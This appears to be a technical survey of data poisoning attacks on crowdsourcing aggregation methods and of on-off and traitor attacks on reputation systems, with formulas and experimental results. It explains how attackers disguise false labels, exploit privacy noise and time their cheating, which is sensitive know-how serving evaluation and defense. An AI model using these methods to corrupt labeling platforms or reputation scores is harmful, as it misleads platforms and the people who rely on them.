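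Some crowds report numbers, such as temperatures or ratings of how much emotion a text expresses. An attacker can then shift the result a little without having to overturn it. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) measure damage as the average squared distance between the targeted items' estimates before and after the attack. They require each malicious number to lie between the lowest and highest honest numbers for the item, so that it isn't an outlier. The attack therefore can't change the estimate for an item on which all the honest workers agree exactly.

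They attack CRH and a second method, the Gaussian truth model (GTM). GTM first puts all the values on a standard scale and assumes that each worker's numbers scatter around the truth with a variance σ². A worker's weight is 1/σ². The model alternates between two updates:

estimate = (μ₀/σ₀² + Σ x/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σ²)

σ² = (2b + sum of the worker's squared deviations) / (2(a + 1) + n)

Here x is a worker's number for the item, n is how many items the worker answered, μ₀ is a prior guess about the true values, and σ₀² is the uncertainty of that guess. The settings a and b keep a worker with few answers from appearing perfect. GTM's weights are more sensitive to reliability than CRH's, since halving a worker's variance doubles the weight. CRH takes a logarithm, so halving a worker's deviation adds only about 0.7 to the weight.

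The attack has the same two alternating steps as the others. The attacker runs the aggregation method, then adjusts each malicious number while the weights stay fixed. For CRH, the adjustment is proportional to:

2 × (estimate under attack − original estimate) × w / (total weight on the item)

If the new number falls outside the honest range, the attacker moves it back to the edge.

Fang and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to the fact that it drops targets where it has little chance of succeeding. This formula alone doesn't produce that behavior, because it always pushes the estimate away from its original value, and pushes harder the farther the estimate has already moved. If the attack does drop some targets, the cause must be the starting values, the step sizes or the point at which the search stops.

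The attackers got higher weights than honest workers under CRH, but this may be partly because they gave fewer ratings. In the Emotion dataset, 38 workers gave 7,000 ratings, or about 184 each. When 10% of the workers are malicious, there are four malicious accounts, and each of the 60 targets gets one malicious rating, so each account gives about 15. The CRH formula in this experiment adds up a worker's squared deviations without dividing by the number of ratings. A malicious worker could therefore have an average squared deviation about 12 times that of an honest worker and still get the same weight. GTM accounts for the number of ratings, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

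### What "optimal" means here

Both papers by Miao and colleagues describe the result as an optimal attack strategy, though the conclusion of the CRH paper calls it "(approximately) optimal". No one has shown how close the strategy comes to the true optimum.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global maximum, and these searches use an incomplete gradient, so they may not even reach the nearest local maximum. The sigmoid only approximates the number of flipped items. Rounding the labels at the end can also undo part of the gain, because a label of 0.51 becomes 1, just as a label of 0.99 does.

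Grazzi and colleagues require the follower, here the aggregation method, to have a single best response. Dawid–Skene doesn't meet this condition, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout a solution fits the answers equally well, and only the starting point determines which version the method returns. The attacker therefore optimizes against the output of one run and has to guess how the platform starts its own. This may matter little for CRH and GTM. Fang and colleagues gave the attacker and the platform different random starting weights, and the attack worked as well as before.

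The published attacks therefore give a platform only a lower bound on the damage a fully informed attacker could do. A method that withstands them might still fail against an attack found by a better search.

It also isn't clear how much of the damage comes from the optimization. The three papers compare their attacks with workers who always vote for a wrong answer, give random answers, or always report the highest number in the honest range. None of these comparisons includes a simple disguise, such as lying only where the vote is close and agreeing everywhere else. The results are therefore good evidence that disguise helps an attacker, but weak evidence that the attacker must solve a bilevel problem to find a disguise. When Tahmasebian and colleagues compared simple and optimized targeted attacks, the simple ones did better when there were few attackers.

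### Damage to Dawid–Skene

Miao and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene attack on the smile photographs, the product comparisons and the tweets. They kept the honest labels and added malicious workers, each of whom labeled as many randomly chosen items as the average honest worker. The attacker knew every honest label and chose the malicious workers' labels, but not which items they labeled. The results are averages over 50 runs of each experiment.

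When 27% of the workers were malicious, the disguised attack changed nearly half of the smile labels, while constant contradiction and random answers changed very few. The disguised attack changed less than 30% of the labels on the product comparisons and at most about 2% on the tweets.

The attack also worked with only two malicious workers. Each gave 250 labels, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, and together they changed the smile labels of over 213 photographs, more than 10% of the total. They labeled at most 500 photographs between them. Some of the changes may have been on photographs that neither had labeled, because their labels also alter the estimated accuracies of the honest workers.

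In a separate test with 5% malicious workers, Dawid–Skene gave the disguised attackers high values of α and β compared with honest workers. Workers who answered at random got values around 0.5, and those who always contradicted the consensus got very low ones. A platform that looked for attackers among its lowest-rated workers would have caught this last group but missed the disguised attackers.

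### Why the change rate overstates the harm

These percentages are change rates, so they count repaired labels as well as spoiled ones.

With two possible labels, every flip is one or the other, and the loss of accuracy is:

loss = change rate × (2q − 1)

where q is the share of the flipped labels that were correct before the attack. If q is 100%, the loss equals the change rate. If q is 70%, a change rate of 50% costs only 20 points of accuracy, and if q is 50%, it costs nothing.

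In a disguised attack, q is probably well below the system's overall accuracy, because the attacker looks for items that are easy to flip. These are mostly items that honest workers disagreed about, and the system is more likely to have those wrong already. Miao and colleagues measured damage in this experiment only by the change rate, so the loss of accuracy on the smile photographs could be much smaller than 50 points.

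Even so, a change rate near 50% is very bad, because replacing every label with a coin toss would also change about half of them. With more than two possible answers, the change rate can overstate the harm in another way, because an attack may replace one wrong answer with another.

The change rate is still useful to an attacker, who usually doesn't know the true labels either and can only try to change the inferred ones. It also lets researchers test attacks on data without known true labels. But to measure how much an attack would reduce accuracy, a platform needs at least a sample of items with known answers.

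### Why the tweets barely changed

Each tweet had 20 honest labels, each photograph about eight and each product comparison three. Items with more honest labels also got more malicious ones. At 27% malicious workers, each product comparison got about one malicious label on average and each tweet about seven. The ratio of malicious to honest labels was the same in every dataset, so having more honest labels did not necessarily give more protection.

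The tweets were still safer because a larger sample of honest workers is more predictable. Suppose honest workers are right 80% of the time and all votes count equally. With three honest labels, there is a 38% chance that the vote is two to one for the truth. One malicious label then makes it a tie, which the attacker wins with any advantage in weight. With 20 honest labels, the truth leads by 12 votes on average, and there is only about an 8% chance that the lead is smaller than seven, which is when seven malicious labels can overturn it.

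A good reputation widens the attacker's choice somewhat, but there were still few tweets worth lying about.

Redundancy isn't the only factor, though. The product comparisons had the fewest honest labels per item, but the attack changed fewer of them than of the photographs. Workers probably disagreed more often about whether a smile showed real enjoyment than about whether two descriptions referred to the same product. An attacker needs items on which the honest vote is close, which can happen because there are few labels or because the question is hard.

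### Damage to CRH

For the CRH attack, Miao and colleagues built an Android app with 19 trivia questions, each with four possible answers. They recruited 30 smartphone users, who could answer as many questions as they liked. After collecting the honest answers, they added malicious workers who each answered ten randomly chosen questions.

The disguised attack changed 20% of the final answers with less than 12% malicious workers, while an attack by workers who always backed the runner-up needed about 21%. In a crowd of this size, that is four or five accounts instead of eight to change about four answers. With the malicious share fixed at 10%, disguised workers had to answer ten questions each to change 20% of the final answers, and workers who always backed the runner-up had to answer 18.

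Disguise therefore cut the number of accounts the attacker needed by nearly half, a much smaller advantage than on the smile photographs. One likely reason is that CRH weights don't differ much in a crowd of this size. A worker with three times the average deviation keeps about 70% of the weight of a worker with average deviation, so even someone who always lies can do some harm.

The targeted attack was harder. It usually needed only one or two fewer malicious workers than always voting for the target answer, and the attacker needed more workers when there were more targets. The target answer may have hardly any honest votes, whereas when the leading answer is correct, the runner-up is the wrong answer with the most support.

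The experiment is too small for precise conclusions because one question more or less changes the result by five percentage points, although averaging over 20 runs reduces this effect somewhat.

### Damage to numerical estimates

In the Emotion dataset used by Fang and colleagues, workers rate texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, the attack on CRH produced an average estimation error of 93.69. This error is a squared distance, so the typical shift is its square root, about 9.7 points on a scale 200 points wide. By comparison, the honest workers' own ratings in this dataset are typically about 29 points off.

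An average of squares can also hide an uneven result. The figure would be about the same if the attack moved one target in four by 19 points and left the others alone. Fang and colleagues call it an estimation error, but it measures the distance between the estimates before and after the attack, just as the change rate compares labels before and after. An attack that moved an estimate 10 points closer to the truth would get the same score as one that moved it 10 points further away.

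A shift of 10 points is still large for so few malicious ratings. Each target had at least ten honest ratings and usually only one malicious one. In a plain average of 11 ratings, the malicious one moves the result by an eleventh of its distance from the honest average, so it would have to be about 106 points away to cause a shift of 9.7. The attackers had to stay within the range of the honest ratings, which is probably much narrower than 106 points on most texts. If so, their ratings must have had considerably more influence than they would in a plain average.

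## How much must the attacker know?

The attacks in the previous section assume an attacker who sees every honest answer and knows how the platform combines them. Few real attackers would have both advantages, so the damage figures may exaggerate the threat. Several papers relax one assumption or the other and measure how much damage the attacks still do.

Seeing the honest answers helps an attacker mostly by showing where the vote is close. With three honest answers per item, each right 80% of the time, an attacker who can see them lies only on the 38% of items where the truth leads two to one. An attacker who lies about the same number of items without seeing the answers faces a unanimous vote about half the time. Those lies fail and lower the attacker's accuracy to about 80%, the same as everyone else's, so even the lies on two-to-one items only produce ties.

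The consensus is easier to guess, because anyone good at the task can work out the right answer, and the majority usually gives that answer.

### Seeing only some of the answers

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao and colleagues also test an attacker who knows the honest workers' labels for only some of the items. The malicious workers label only those items, and the attacker runs the usual search as if they were the whole dataset. The share of items visible to the attacker ranges from 30% to 100%. Malicious workers make up 3% of the crowd, or two accounts for the smile photographs, six for the product comparisons and three for the tweets.

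The attack changed more labels than random answers or constant contradiction did at every level of knowledge, and its advantage grew as the malicious workers could see more of the items. On the smile photographs, Dawid–Skene still rated these workers as highly reliable when they could see only 30% of the items. The damage was small on the other two datasets. Even with full knowledge, the attack changed at most about 2% of the product labels and 1% of the tweet labels.

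This restriction is fairly mild, because an attacker has little use for the answers to items their accounts never label. Two accounts that each label 277 photographs together cover about 520 of the 2,134 if they choose from the whole set, and about 430 if they choose from the visible 30%. The attacker also sees every honest label on each visible item, so they know exactly which votes are close. They mainly lose precision in estimating the honest workers' accuracies, which also depend on those workers' answers to hidden items.

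Fang and colleagues limit the attacker's knowledge to better fit someone who has bribed a few workers or stolen their passwords. This attacker knows the aggregation method but sees only some workers' numbers for each targeted item, and nothing about the other items. To decide which way to push the result, the attacker needs an estimate of what it was before the attack. Fang and colleagues compute this by bootstrapping. They draw workers at random from the visible ones, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the visible group, and take the weighted average of their numbers. They do this 500 times and average the results.

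With 20% malicious workers, the attack did more damage as the attacker saw more of the honest workers' numbers. In most cases it did more damage than reporting random numbers or always reporting the highest value. Bootstrapping helped only slightly. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a more accurate estimate, but resampling adds no information. If all workers have equal weights, the average over many resamples converges to the plain average of the visible numbers, so an attacker could skip bootstrapping and lose very little.

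A partial view also limits how far the attacker can push, because the malicious numbers must stay within the honest range and the attacker knows only the range of the visible numbers. If honest numbers follow a normal distribution, five of them span on average about three-quarters of the range that ten do.

### Attacking an unknown method

A platform may keep its aggregation method secret. Chen and colleagues designed their attack, SubPac, for this case. It relies on the fact that many aggregation methods have the same form: each answer adds some weight to each possible label, and the label with the highest total wins. For items with two possible labels, the weights are:

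| Method | Weight added to the label the worker chose | Weight added to the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted majority voting | the worker's weight | 0 |
| ZenCrowd | ln p | ln(1 − p) |
| Dawid–Skene, if the worker answered 1 | ln α | ln(1 − β) |
| Dawid–Skene, if the worker answered 0 | ln β | ln(1 − α) |

ZenCrowd is similar to Dawid–Skene but simpler, with one accuracy p per worker. The difference between its two weights is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds weight. Dawid–Skene also adds the logarithm of each label's overall share.

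An attacker who doesn't know the platform's method picks one of these four as a substitute, computes an attack on it, and hopes that the attack also works on the real one.

SubPac also chooses which items to label, whereas the malicious workers in the experiments by Miao and colleagues had to label whatever they received. The attacker has a fixed budget of labels and looks for the items and answers that minimize:

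loss = −(average change in the inferred labels) + λ × (malicious workers' average disagreement with the labels inferred before the attack)

The first term rewards damage and the second rewards disguise. For every account and item, the search uses one number between 0 and 1 to represent whether the account labels the item, and another to represent which label it gives. It repeatedly fits the substitute method to all the labels, then adjusts both sets of numbers to lower the loss. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the total number of malicious labels within the budget.

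On all four datasets, SubPac spoiled more correct labels against Dawid–Skene than the earlier attack by Miao and colleagues did with the same number of malicious labels. Its lead grew as the malicious accounts labeled more items. Chen and colleagues credit SubPac's choice of items, which lets the accounts concentrate on items where honest workers disagree. The two attacks also have different disguise terms, so the choice of items may not explain the whole difference.

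Not every attacker can choose which items to answer. A driver can decide which road to report on, and a marketplace may let workers skip tasks, but a platform can prevent this by assigning items at random and not allowing skipping.

### Does the attack carry over to other methods?

Chen and colleagues computed an attack for each of the four substitutes and tried each attack on eight methods: the substitutes themselves and four others that estimate reliability (CATD, GLAD, KOS and VI-BP). Five malicious accounts each labeled half of the items, and the attacker could see all the honest labels. The earlier comparison of Dawid–Skene with majority voting comes from this test. The table gives the share of correct labels that each attack spoiled, averaged over the eight methods, with the lowest result against any one method in parentheses.

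| Attack built for | Order of events | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 45% (0%) | 39% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 57% (2%) |
| Weighted majority voting | 21% (0%) | 34% (0%) | 13% (0%) | 55% (1%) |
| ZenCrowd | 20% (16%) | 55% (28%) | 10% (7%) | 40% (1%) |
| Dawid–Skene | 32% (22%) | 27% (19%) | 12% (9%) | 71% (46%) |

Majority voting and Dawid–Skene were equally good substitutes on average, at about 36% across all methods and datasets. But the effect of the attack built for majority voting varied widely. On the order-of-events data, it spoiled 99% of the correct labels under KOS and none under Dawid–Skene. The attack built for Dawid–Skene did substantial damage to every method, so it is the safer choice for an attacker who gets only one try.

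The all-or-nothing results probably come from the feedback between flipped items and reliability weights, which either sets off a chain reaction or never starts.

Chen and colleagues recommend both probabilistic methods, Dawid–Skene and ZenCrowd, as substitutes, but their results support only Dawid–Skene. On the product comparisons, the attack built for ZenCrowd spoiled 2% of the correct labels under Dawid–Skene and 1% under GLAD.

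Keeping the method secret therefore gives a platform little protection against an attacker who can see the honest labels. This may not hold for very different methods, since the test didn't include a neural network such as LAA-S.

### Both restrictions at once

Chen and colleagues also tested SubPac when the attacker didn't know the platform's method and could see only some of the honest labels. The platform used weighted majority voting, while the attacker used Dawid–Skene as the substitute and saw the honest labels for only 30% of the items. Five malicious accounts, or one on the product data, each labeled 30% of the items. The table shows the share of correct labels that became wrong.

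| Dataset | SubPac | Attack by Miao and colleagues | Constant contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 1.84% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Sentence pairs | 1.39% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| Tweets | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Products | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.20% |

SubPac did between 2.5 and 23 times as much damage as the earlier attack, but the totals were tiny, at most nine labels for event ordering, 11 for sentence pairs, two for tweets and 25 for products.

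When the attacker could see all honest labels and each account labeled half of the items, the same substitute had spoiled between 12% and 48% of the correct labels under weighted majority voting. On the first three datasets, the number of malicious labels fell by 40% between the two tests, but the damage fell by at least 93%.

Part of the reason may be that SubPac could no longer choose which items to label. The accounts label only items whose honest labels they can see, and there were just enough of these to fill each account's quota, so every account had to label all of them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of seeing fewer labels and having no choice of items. It does show that an attack can go from very damaging to nearly harmless under conditions that are still generous to the attacker.

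### Ten test questions

A direct check can still catch an attack that fools the aggregation method. Chen and colleagues scored two malicious workers per dataset on ten gold questions, for which the platform already has the correct answers.

| Dataset | Malicious workers using SubPac | Honest workers |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Tweets | 86.9% | 79.5% |
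| Products | 90.5% | 78.6% |

They conclude that the malicious workers looked more capable than honest ones on average. This is true on the tweet and product datasets, but on the other two the malicious workers scored about nine points lower. The averages over all four datasets are nearly equal, at 81.7% and 81.4%. SubPac's accounts can pass for ordinary workers on this test, but they don't reliably look better.

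Workers who followed the earlier attack scored far below the honest workers, even though Dawid–Skene rates such workers highly. The likely cause is how each attack rewards disguise. Miao and colleagues reward high estimated accuracy after the attack, when every successful lie counts as a correct answer, although it would still be wrong on a gold question. SubPac rewards agreement with the labels inferred before the attack, which are mostly true, so its accounts score better on gold questions.

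### Lies that look like privacy noise

Crowd-sensing systems collect readings from people's phones and other devices, and some protect privacy by having workers add random noise to their readings before sending them. Differential privacy is the formal version of this. The noise gives attackers another disguise, because honest workers are also expected to send inaccurate values. *Disguised as Privacy* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on numerical data that passes off malicious values as privacy noise, and reports that stronger privacy made the system more vulnerable.

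Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing*, built a similar attack for categorical answers. When there are two possible answers, an honest worker sends the real one with probability p and the other one with probability q:

p = exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)), q = 1 − p

The privacy budget ε controls the noise. At ε = 3, workers send their real answer 95% of the time, and at ε = 1 only 73% of the time. This noise pulls the average toward the middle, so the server corrects for it by dividing by p − q.

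The correction is right for honest workers, but malicious workers don't add noise, so the server exaggerates their answers. At ε = 1 it multiplies them by 2.2, so one malicious answer moves the estimate as much as 2.2 honest answers of the same weight do on average. At ε = 3 the factor is only 1.1. The noise also makes honest workers disagree with the consensus more often, which makes the attackers' records look better by comparison.

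In the experiments, 15% of the workers were malicious by default. The attacker knew the aggregation method (CRH) and the privacy protocol, and saw the data of 30% of the honest workers. The attack did more damage when the attacker could see more workers' data.

On the smile photographs, Zheng and colleagues report that reducing ε from 3 to 1, which adds noise, made the attack 86.4% more effective. This figure overstates the attacker's contribution because their measure counts every wrong label after the attack, including those that the noise alone would have caused. The results are better evidence that the attack did more damage than four alternatives at the same noise level, and that its lead grew as the noise increased.

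The other dataset, 300 tweets about the weather, is less informative because the server averages category numbers. For example, a tie between "neutral" (1) and "not related to the weather" (3) becomes "positive" (2).

To simplify the computation, Zheng and colleagues have all the malicious workers submit identical answers. A platform could easily check for this, because honest workers who add random noise would almost never match one another on a long list of items.

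### Learning from the results

An attacker who knows little in advance might learn by trial and error. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems*, applied reinforcement learning to an attacker who can observe only part of the system. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward based on the outcome, and gradually favors the actions that led to higher rewards. A poisoning program could submit answers, check how far the published result moved, and adjust its answers in the next round. In principle, it wouldn't need a copy of the aggregation method.

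An attacker that learns by trial and error would need many rounds and a result it can see. A navigation app meets these conditions because its map changes all the time and anyone can look at it, but a company that collects labels once and keeps the dataset private does not. Failed experiments also lower the accounts' reliability, which the attack depends on.

### How realistic is each level of knowledge?

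An attacker can realistically see every honest answer when the answers are public. Fang and colleagues give the example of weather stations that upload their readings to a shared website. An insider or a data breach could also expose the answers. On a private labeling platform, an outsider is much less likely to see them all. Eavesdropping, which Miao and colleagues suggest, would usually mean breaking the encryption between the workers and the server.

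Seeing some workers' answers is more plausible, but 30% of the workers is a lot. In the smile dataset, it means 19 of the 64 honest workers. An attacker who stole those workers' passwords to see their answers could also vote from their accounts. Together with the 11 malicious accounts that make up a 15% share, the attacker would then control 40% of the crowd and have little need for camouflage.

Three accomplices are easier to recruit but reveal much less. Each worker labeled about 13% of the photographs. Three of them would therefore show the attacker at least one honest label on about a third of the photographs and two or more on about 5%, which is rarely enough to tell whether a vote is close.

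Of the things an attacker might need to know, the aggregation method is the easiest to find out or do without. Some companies publish theirs, as Amazon did for Ground Truth. Zheng and colleagues think it is hard for attackers to learn a method that runs on the platform's own server, but the results with substitute methods suggest that a good guess is often enough.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, assume the attacker also knows the platform's defense. This is a sensible worst case for designing a defense, but it doesn't describe the usual attacker.

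The most common attacker probably knows only the tasks on their own screen. This is enough for the simple targeted attack that Tahmasebian and colleagues tested, in which the attacker's accounts give false answers only on the targeted tasks. The attacker can't see which votes are close, but can guess that people disagree most about the hard tasks, and a language model might improve the guess.

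## What did marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks learn about participants who turn bad?

The attacks described so far treat a worker's answers as one batch, so the order of true and false answers doesn't matter. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also studied participants in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks who earn a good reputation over many dealings and then exploit it. They are usually called traitors, according to the *Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009).

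### Ways to spend a reputation

In an on-off attack, a participant alternates good and bad behavior so that their score stays high enough for them to keep exploiting others. In an oscillation attack, as Hoffman and colleagues define it, a group splits into teams. One team behaves honestly, which raises its own scores and slows the fall in the cheating team's scores. When the cheaters' scores get too low to be useful, the teams swap roles.

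A seller who is about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation and can cheat as much as possible before leaving. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this the exit problem and consider it extremely difficult to combat.

They also describe value imbalance, in which a seller is honest in small deals and cheats in large ones. Suppose a seller delivers 98 items worth $10 each but takes payment for two $1,000 items without delivering them. The seller has been honest in 98% of deals but has delivered only about a third of the goods by value. A camouflaged attack on labels is very similar, because a reliability weight also counts every item equally, while the attacker cares about only a few.

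### Long memory and short memory

Many systems score participants with the beta reputation formula:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here good and bad are the numbers of honest and dishonest deals. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible level of honesty is, given the record. A newcomer starts at 0.5. After 98 honest deals the score is 0.99, and ten dishonest deals then lower it only to 0.90.

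A system can react faster by using a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.9, the system multiplies both old counts by 0.9 before it adds each new deal, so a deal made 22 deals ago counts for about a tenth of a new one. The two counts can never add up to more than 10, and a long honest record scores 0.92. Five betrayals cut that score to 0.58, and five honest deals then raise it to 0.72.

| | No forgetting, 98 good deals | Forgetting factor 0.9, long honest record |
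|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| After five betrayals | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| After five more honest deals | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Betrayals in a row that take the score below 0.8 | 24 | 2 |

If buyers avoid anyone who scores below 0.8, the first system's long memory lets a seller cheat 24 of them in a row. The second system's short memory limits the seller to two, but it also lets the score recover quickly. Even after five betrayals, 29 honest deals bring it back to 0.90.

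A short memory also hurts honest sellers, who fall below 0.8 if two parcels in a row go missing. According to *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015), a system has to let participants recover from temporary errors, and attackers exploit this by making their bad behavior look like such errors. CORE, a 2002 system for mobile networks that Hoffman and colleagues describe, gives older observations more weight than recent ones so that an occasional lapse does little harm to an honest device's reputation. This also helps a traitor, because its earlier good behavior counts for more than its recent bad behavior.

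### EigenTrust

File-sharing networks had no owner who could vet the participants, or peers. Malicious peers answered almost any request with decoy files that were tampered with or didn't work. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) scores peers by a circular principle like that of truth inference. A peer has a high score if other high-scoring peers have had good experiences with it.

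Each peer i first gives every peer j it has downloaded from a local score, the number of good files minus the number of bad ones. Negative scores become zero. Dividing by the total of i's scores gives c(i, j), the share of i's trust that goes to j. The network then repeats this update until the global scores t settle:

new t(j) = (1 − a) × Σ c(i, j) t(i) + a × p(j)

The sum runs over all peers i. p(j) is an equal share for each of a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and zero for everyone else. The constant a sets how much trust goes back to the pre-trusted peers in each round. Without this term, a group of peers who rated only one another highly could accumulate trust and never pass it on.

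In the simulations, 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, shared a network with varying numbers of malicious peers. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. When 40% of the peers were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. These attackers always sent bad files, so the result resembles Dawid–Skene's success against workers who always lie.

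Kamvar and colleagues then tested camouflage with 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones. The malicious peers sent good files at rates from 0% to 90%. Sending some good files earned them more trust, so other peers downloaded from them more often and they had more chances to pass on bad files. They could earn this trust fairly easily because the local score subtracts the number of bad files from the number of good ones. A peer who sends good files 60% of the time will usually have a positive score with its regular partners.

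The researchers point out that camouflage may take considerable resources, because malicious peers have to supply real files. The need to behave honestly at times is weaker protection in labeling, where a platform usually pays attackers for their honest answers too.

In another of their scenarios, one group of malicious peers sends only good files and uses the trust it earns to vouch for a second group, which sends only bad ones. Checking the first group's files would not expose it. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) addresses this by separating the quality of a peer's service from the quality of its ratings. Each peer gives more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble its own. In the paper's simulations, this weighting worked well against colluding groups, while weighting raters by their general reputation did badly even when there were few malicious peers.

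### A penalty for sudden changes

EigenTrust's local scores take no account of when things happened. A peer who was perfect last year and has cheated ever since can have the same total as one who was unreliable at first and then improved. Srivatsa and colleagues designed TrustGuard to tell them apart. Its trust value has three terms:

trust = αR + βH + γ(R − H)

R is the average rating in the current period and H is a weighted average over earlier periods. The last term measures the change in behavior, and γ is larger when behavior gets worse than when it improves.

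For example, one of their experiments used α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, with γ = 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. If H is a plain average of the last five periods, and a participant with a perfect record starts cheating on every deal, trust falls from 1 to 0.6 after the first bad period. Without the last term, it would fall only to 0.8. If someone who cheated in all five remembered periods becomes honest, trust rises only to 0.25 after the first good period. But after six good periods it is back at 1, because the average no longer includes any of the bad periods.

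Srivatsa and colleagues measure an attacker's cost as the long-run average of actual behavior minus trust score. The cost is high if the attacker must do a lot of honest work before the score rises, and low if the attacker can cheat for a long time before it falls. When trust is an average of past behavior, these two effects cancel out. In their experiments, the cost was close to zero for a system without TrustGuard's protections.

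They simulated a network of about 1,024 participants in which the malicious ones switched between good and bad behavior every ten time units. The attacker's costs for memories of 5, 10 and 15 units were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Tripling the memory from 5 to 15 units raised the cost almost fivefold, although the 15-unit setting also gave history a little more weight.

An attacker who knows the length of the memory can keep the cost down by switching at exactly that interval. Regular switching was the cheapest pattern tested. Switching at random intervals cost the attacker 2.28 times as much, and changing gradually cost 1.36 times as much.

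Keeping a longer history takes more storage, so TrustGuard compresses the older part. Each stored number averages a stretch of time twice as long as the one before, and eight numbers cover about 256 periods. An attacker can still wait for old behavior to drop out of the record, but that takes about 256 periods instead of, say, ten.

Whether a participant's history is worth keeping depends on how reliable the ratings are. Srivatsa and colleagues cite a result by Chrysanthos Dellarocas that feedback from the most recent period is enough. They reply that this result assumes rational participants and error-free feedback, and that keeping a history smooths out errors and dishonest ratings.

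The penalty in these experiments was milder than the design called for. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making γ larger than β when behavior gets worse, but they used 0.2 for γ and 0.8 or 0.9 for β. A stronger penalty would punish both betrayal and honest mistakes more severely.

### Remembering the bad longer than the good

*A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) examines attacks on trust in ad hoc networks, where devices relay each other's messages without central equipment. It proposes countering on-off attacks with adaptive forgetting, in which the forgetting factor depends on the participant's past behavior, so that bad behavior affects trust for longer than good behavior does.

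A simple version of the idea uses the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 for good deals and 0.99 for bad ones, so the system forgets bad deals more slowly. Five bad deals then cut the score of a seller with a long honest record from 0.92 to 0.54, only slightly lower than when the system forgot both kinds equally fast. The main difference is that the seller now needs 308 honest deals to get back to 0.90, instead of 29.

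The rule also penalizes honest sellers who make mistakes. Kamvar and colleagues assumed that good peers have a 5% error rate. A seller with that rate has an average score of about 0.88 with a single factor of 0.9, but about 0.64 with two factors. An attacker can also file false complaints against competitors, and under this rule each complaint does damage for much longer. Hoffman and colleagues give this as the drawback of weighting recent bad behavior more heavily in systems without protection against false reports.

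Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that, against four trust models, an on-off attacker can always choose a cycle of good and bad behavior that works indefinitely. For a fifth model, AER, they prove that no single finite cycle works forever and that the number of honest deals needed to reach a given trust value grows with each cycle. If a system makes each return to good standing harder than the last, a repeat offender eventually can't profit from another cycle, while someone who misbehaved only briefly can still recover.

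### Cheating for profit in a simulated market

Designers usually tested their reputation systems on sellers who cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen also included sellers who followed a cheating strategy. Their simulated market had 1,000 products, 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who cheated strategically. Fourteen days after a deal, the buyer learned whether it was honest and always reported this truthfully to all the other buyers, which made the test as easy as possible for the reputation systems.

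An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit. A cheater shipped nothing and kept the full price, so it could earn as much as an honest seller with a quarter of the sales. The table shows profit per cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. TRAVOS is a variant of beta reputation in which buyers rely on their own experience when they have enough of it. In Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, sellers must stake units of trust on each sale in proportion to its value.

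| Strategy | Beta reputation | TRAVOS | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, open a new account | 59% | 74% | 101% |
| Honest in small deals, cheat in large ones | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Always cheat, keep opening new accounts | 229% | 310% | 292% |

Being honest in small deals and cheating in large ones worked for sellers under beta reputation and TRAVOS, because both systems count every deal equally. The strategy failed under Basic Trunits, where a seller who commits a large fraud loses a large amount of trust.

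Sellers who built a reputation and then cheated did surprisingly badly under beta reputation. Their 15-day cheating spree was timed to end about when the first complaints arrived, and it worked the first time. By the next round, buyers knew enough reliable sellers and preferred them to new accounts. Sellers who never built a reputation earned far more. They offered every product in the market, including ones they couldn't supply, which made it hard for buyers to find honest sellers. In this market, free new accounts were a bigger problem than memory length.

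Kerr and Cohen also let sellers run several strategies at once through separate accounts, without telling them which reputation system the buyers used. These sellers earned 2.9 to 68 times the honest profit across the five systems tested. As with truth inference, keeping the method secret gave little protection.

The exact percentages depend on the setup. Two-thirds of the sellers were cheaters of some kind, and each figure comes from a single run, though the researchers say results varied little between runs. They chose the attack settings without tuning them, so a cheater who tuned them might do better.

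### Sellers who left eBay

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed a panel of eBay sellers over time. Weekly sales grew by 5% before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

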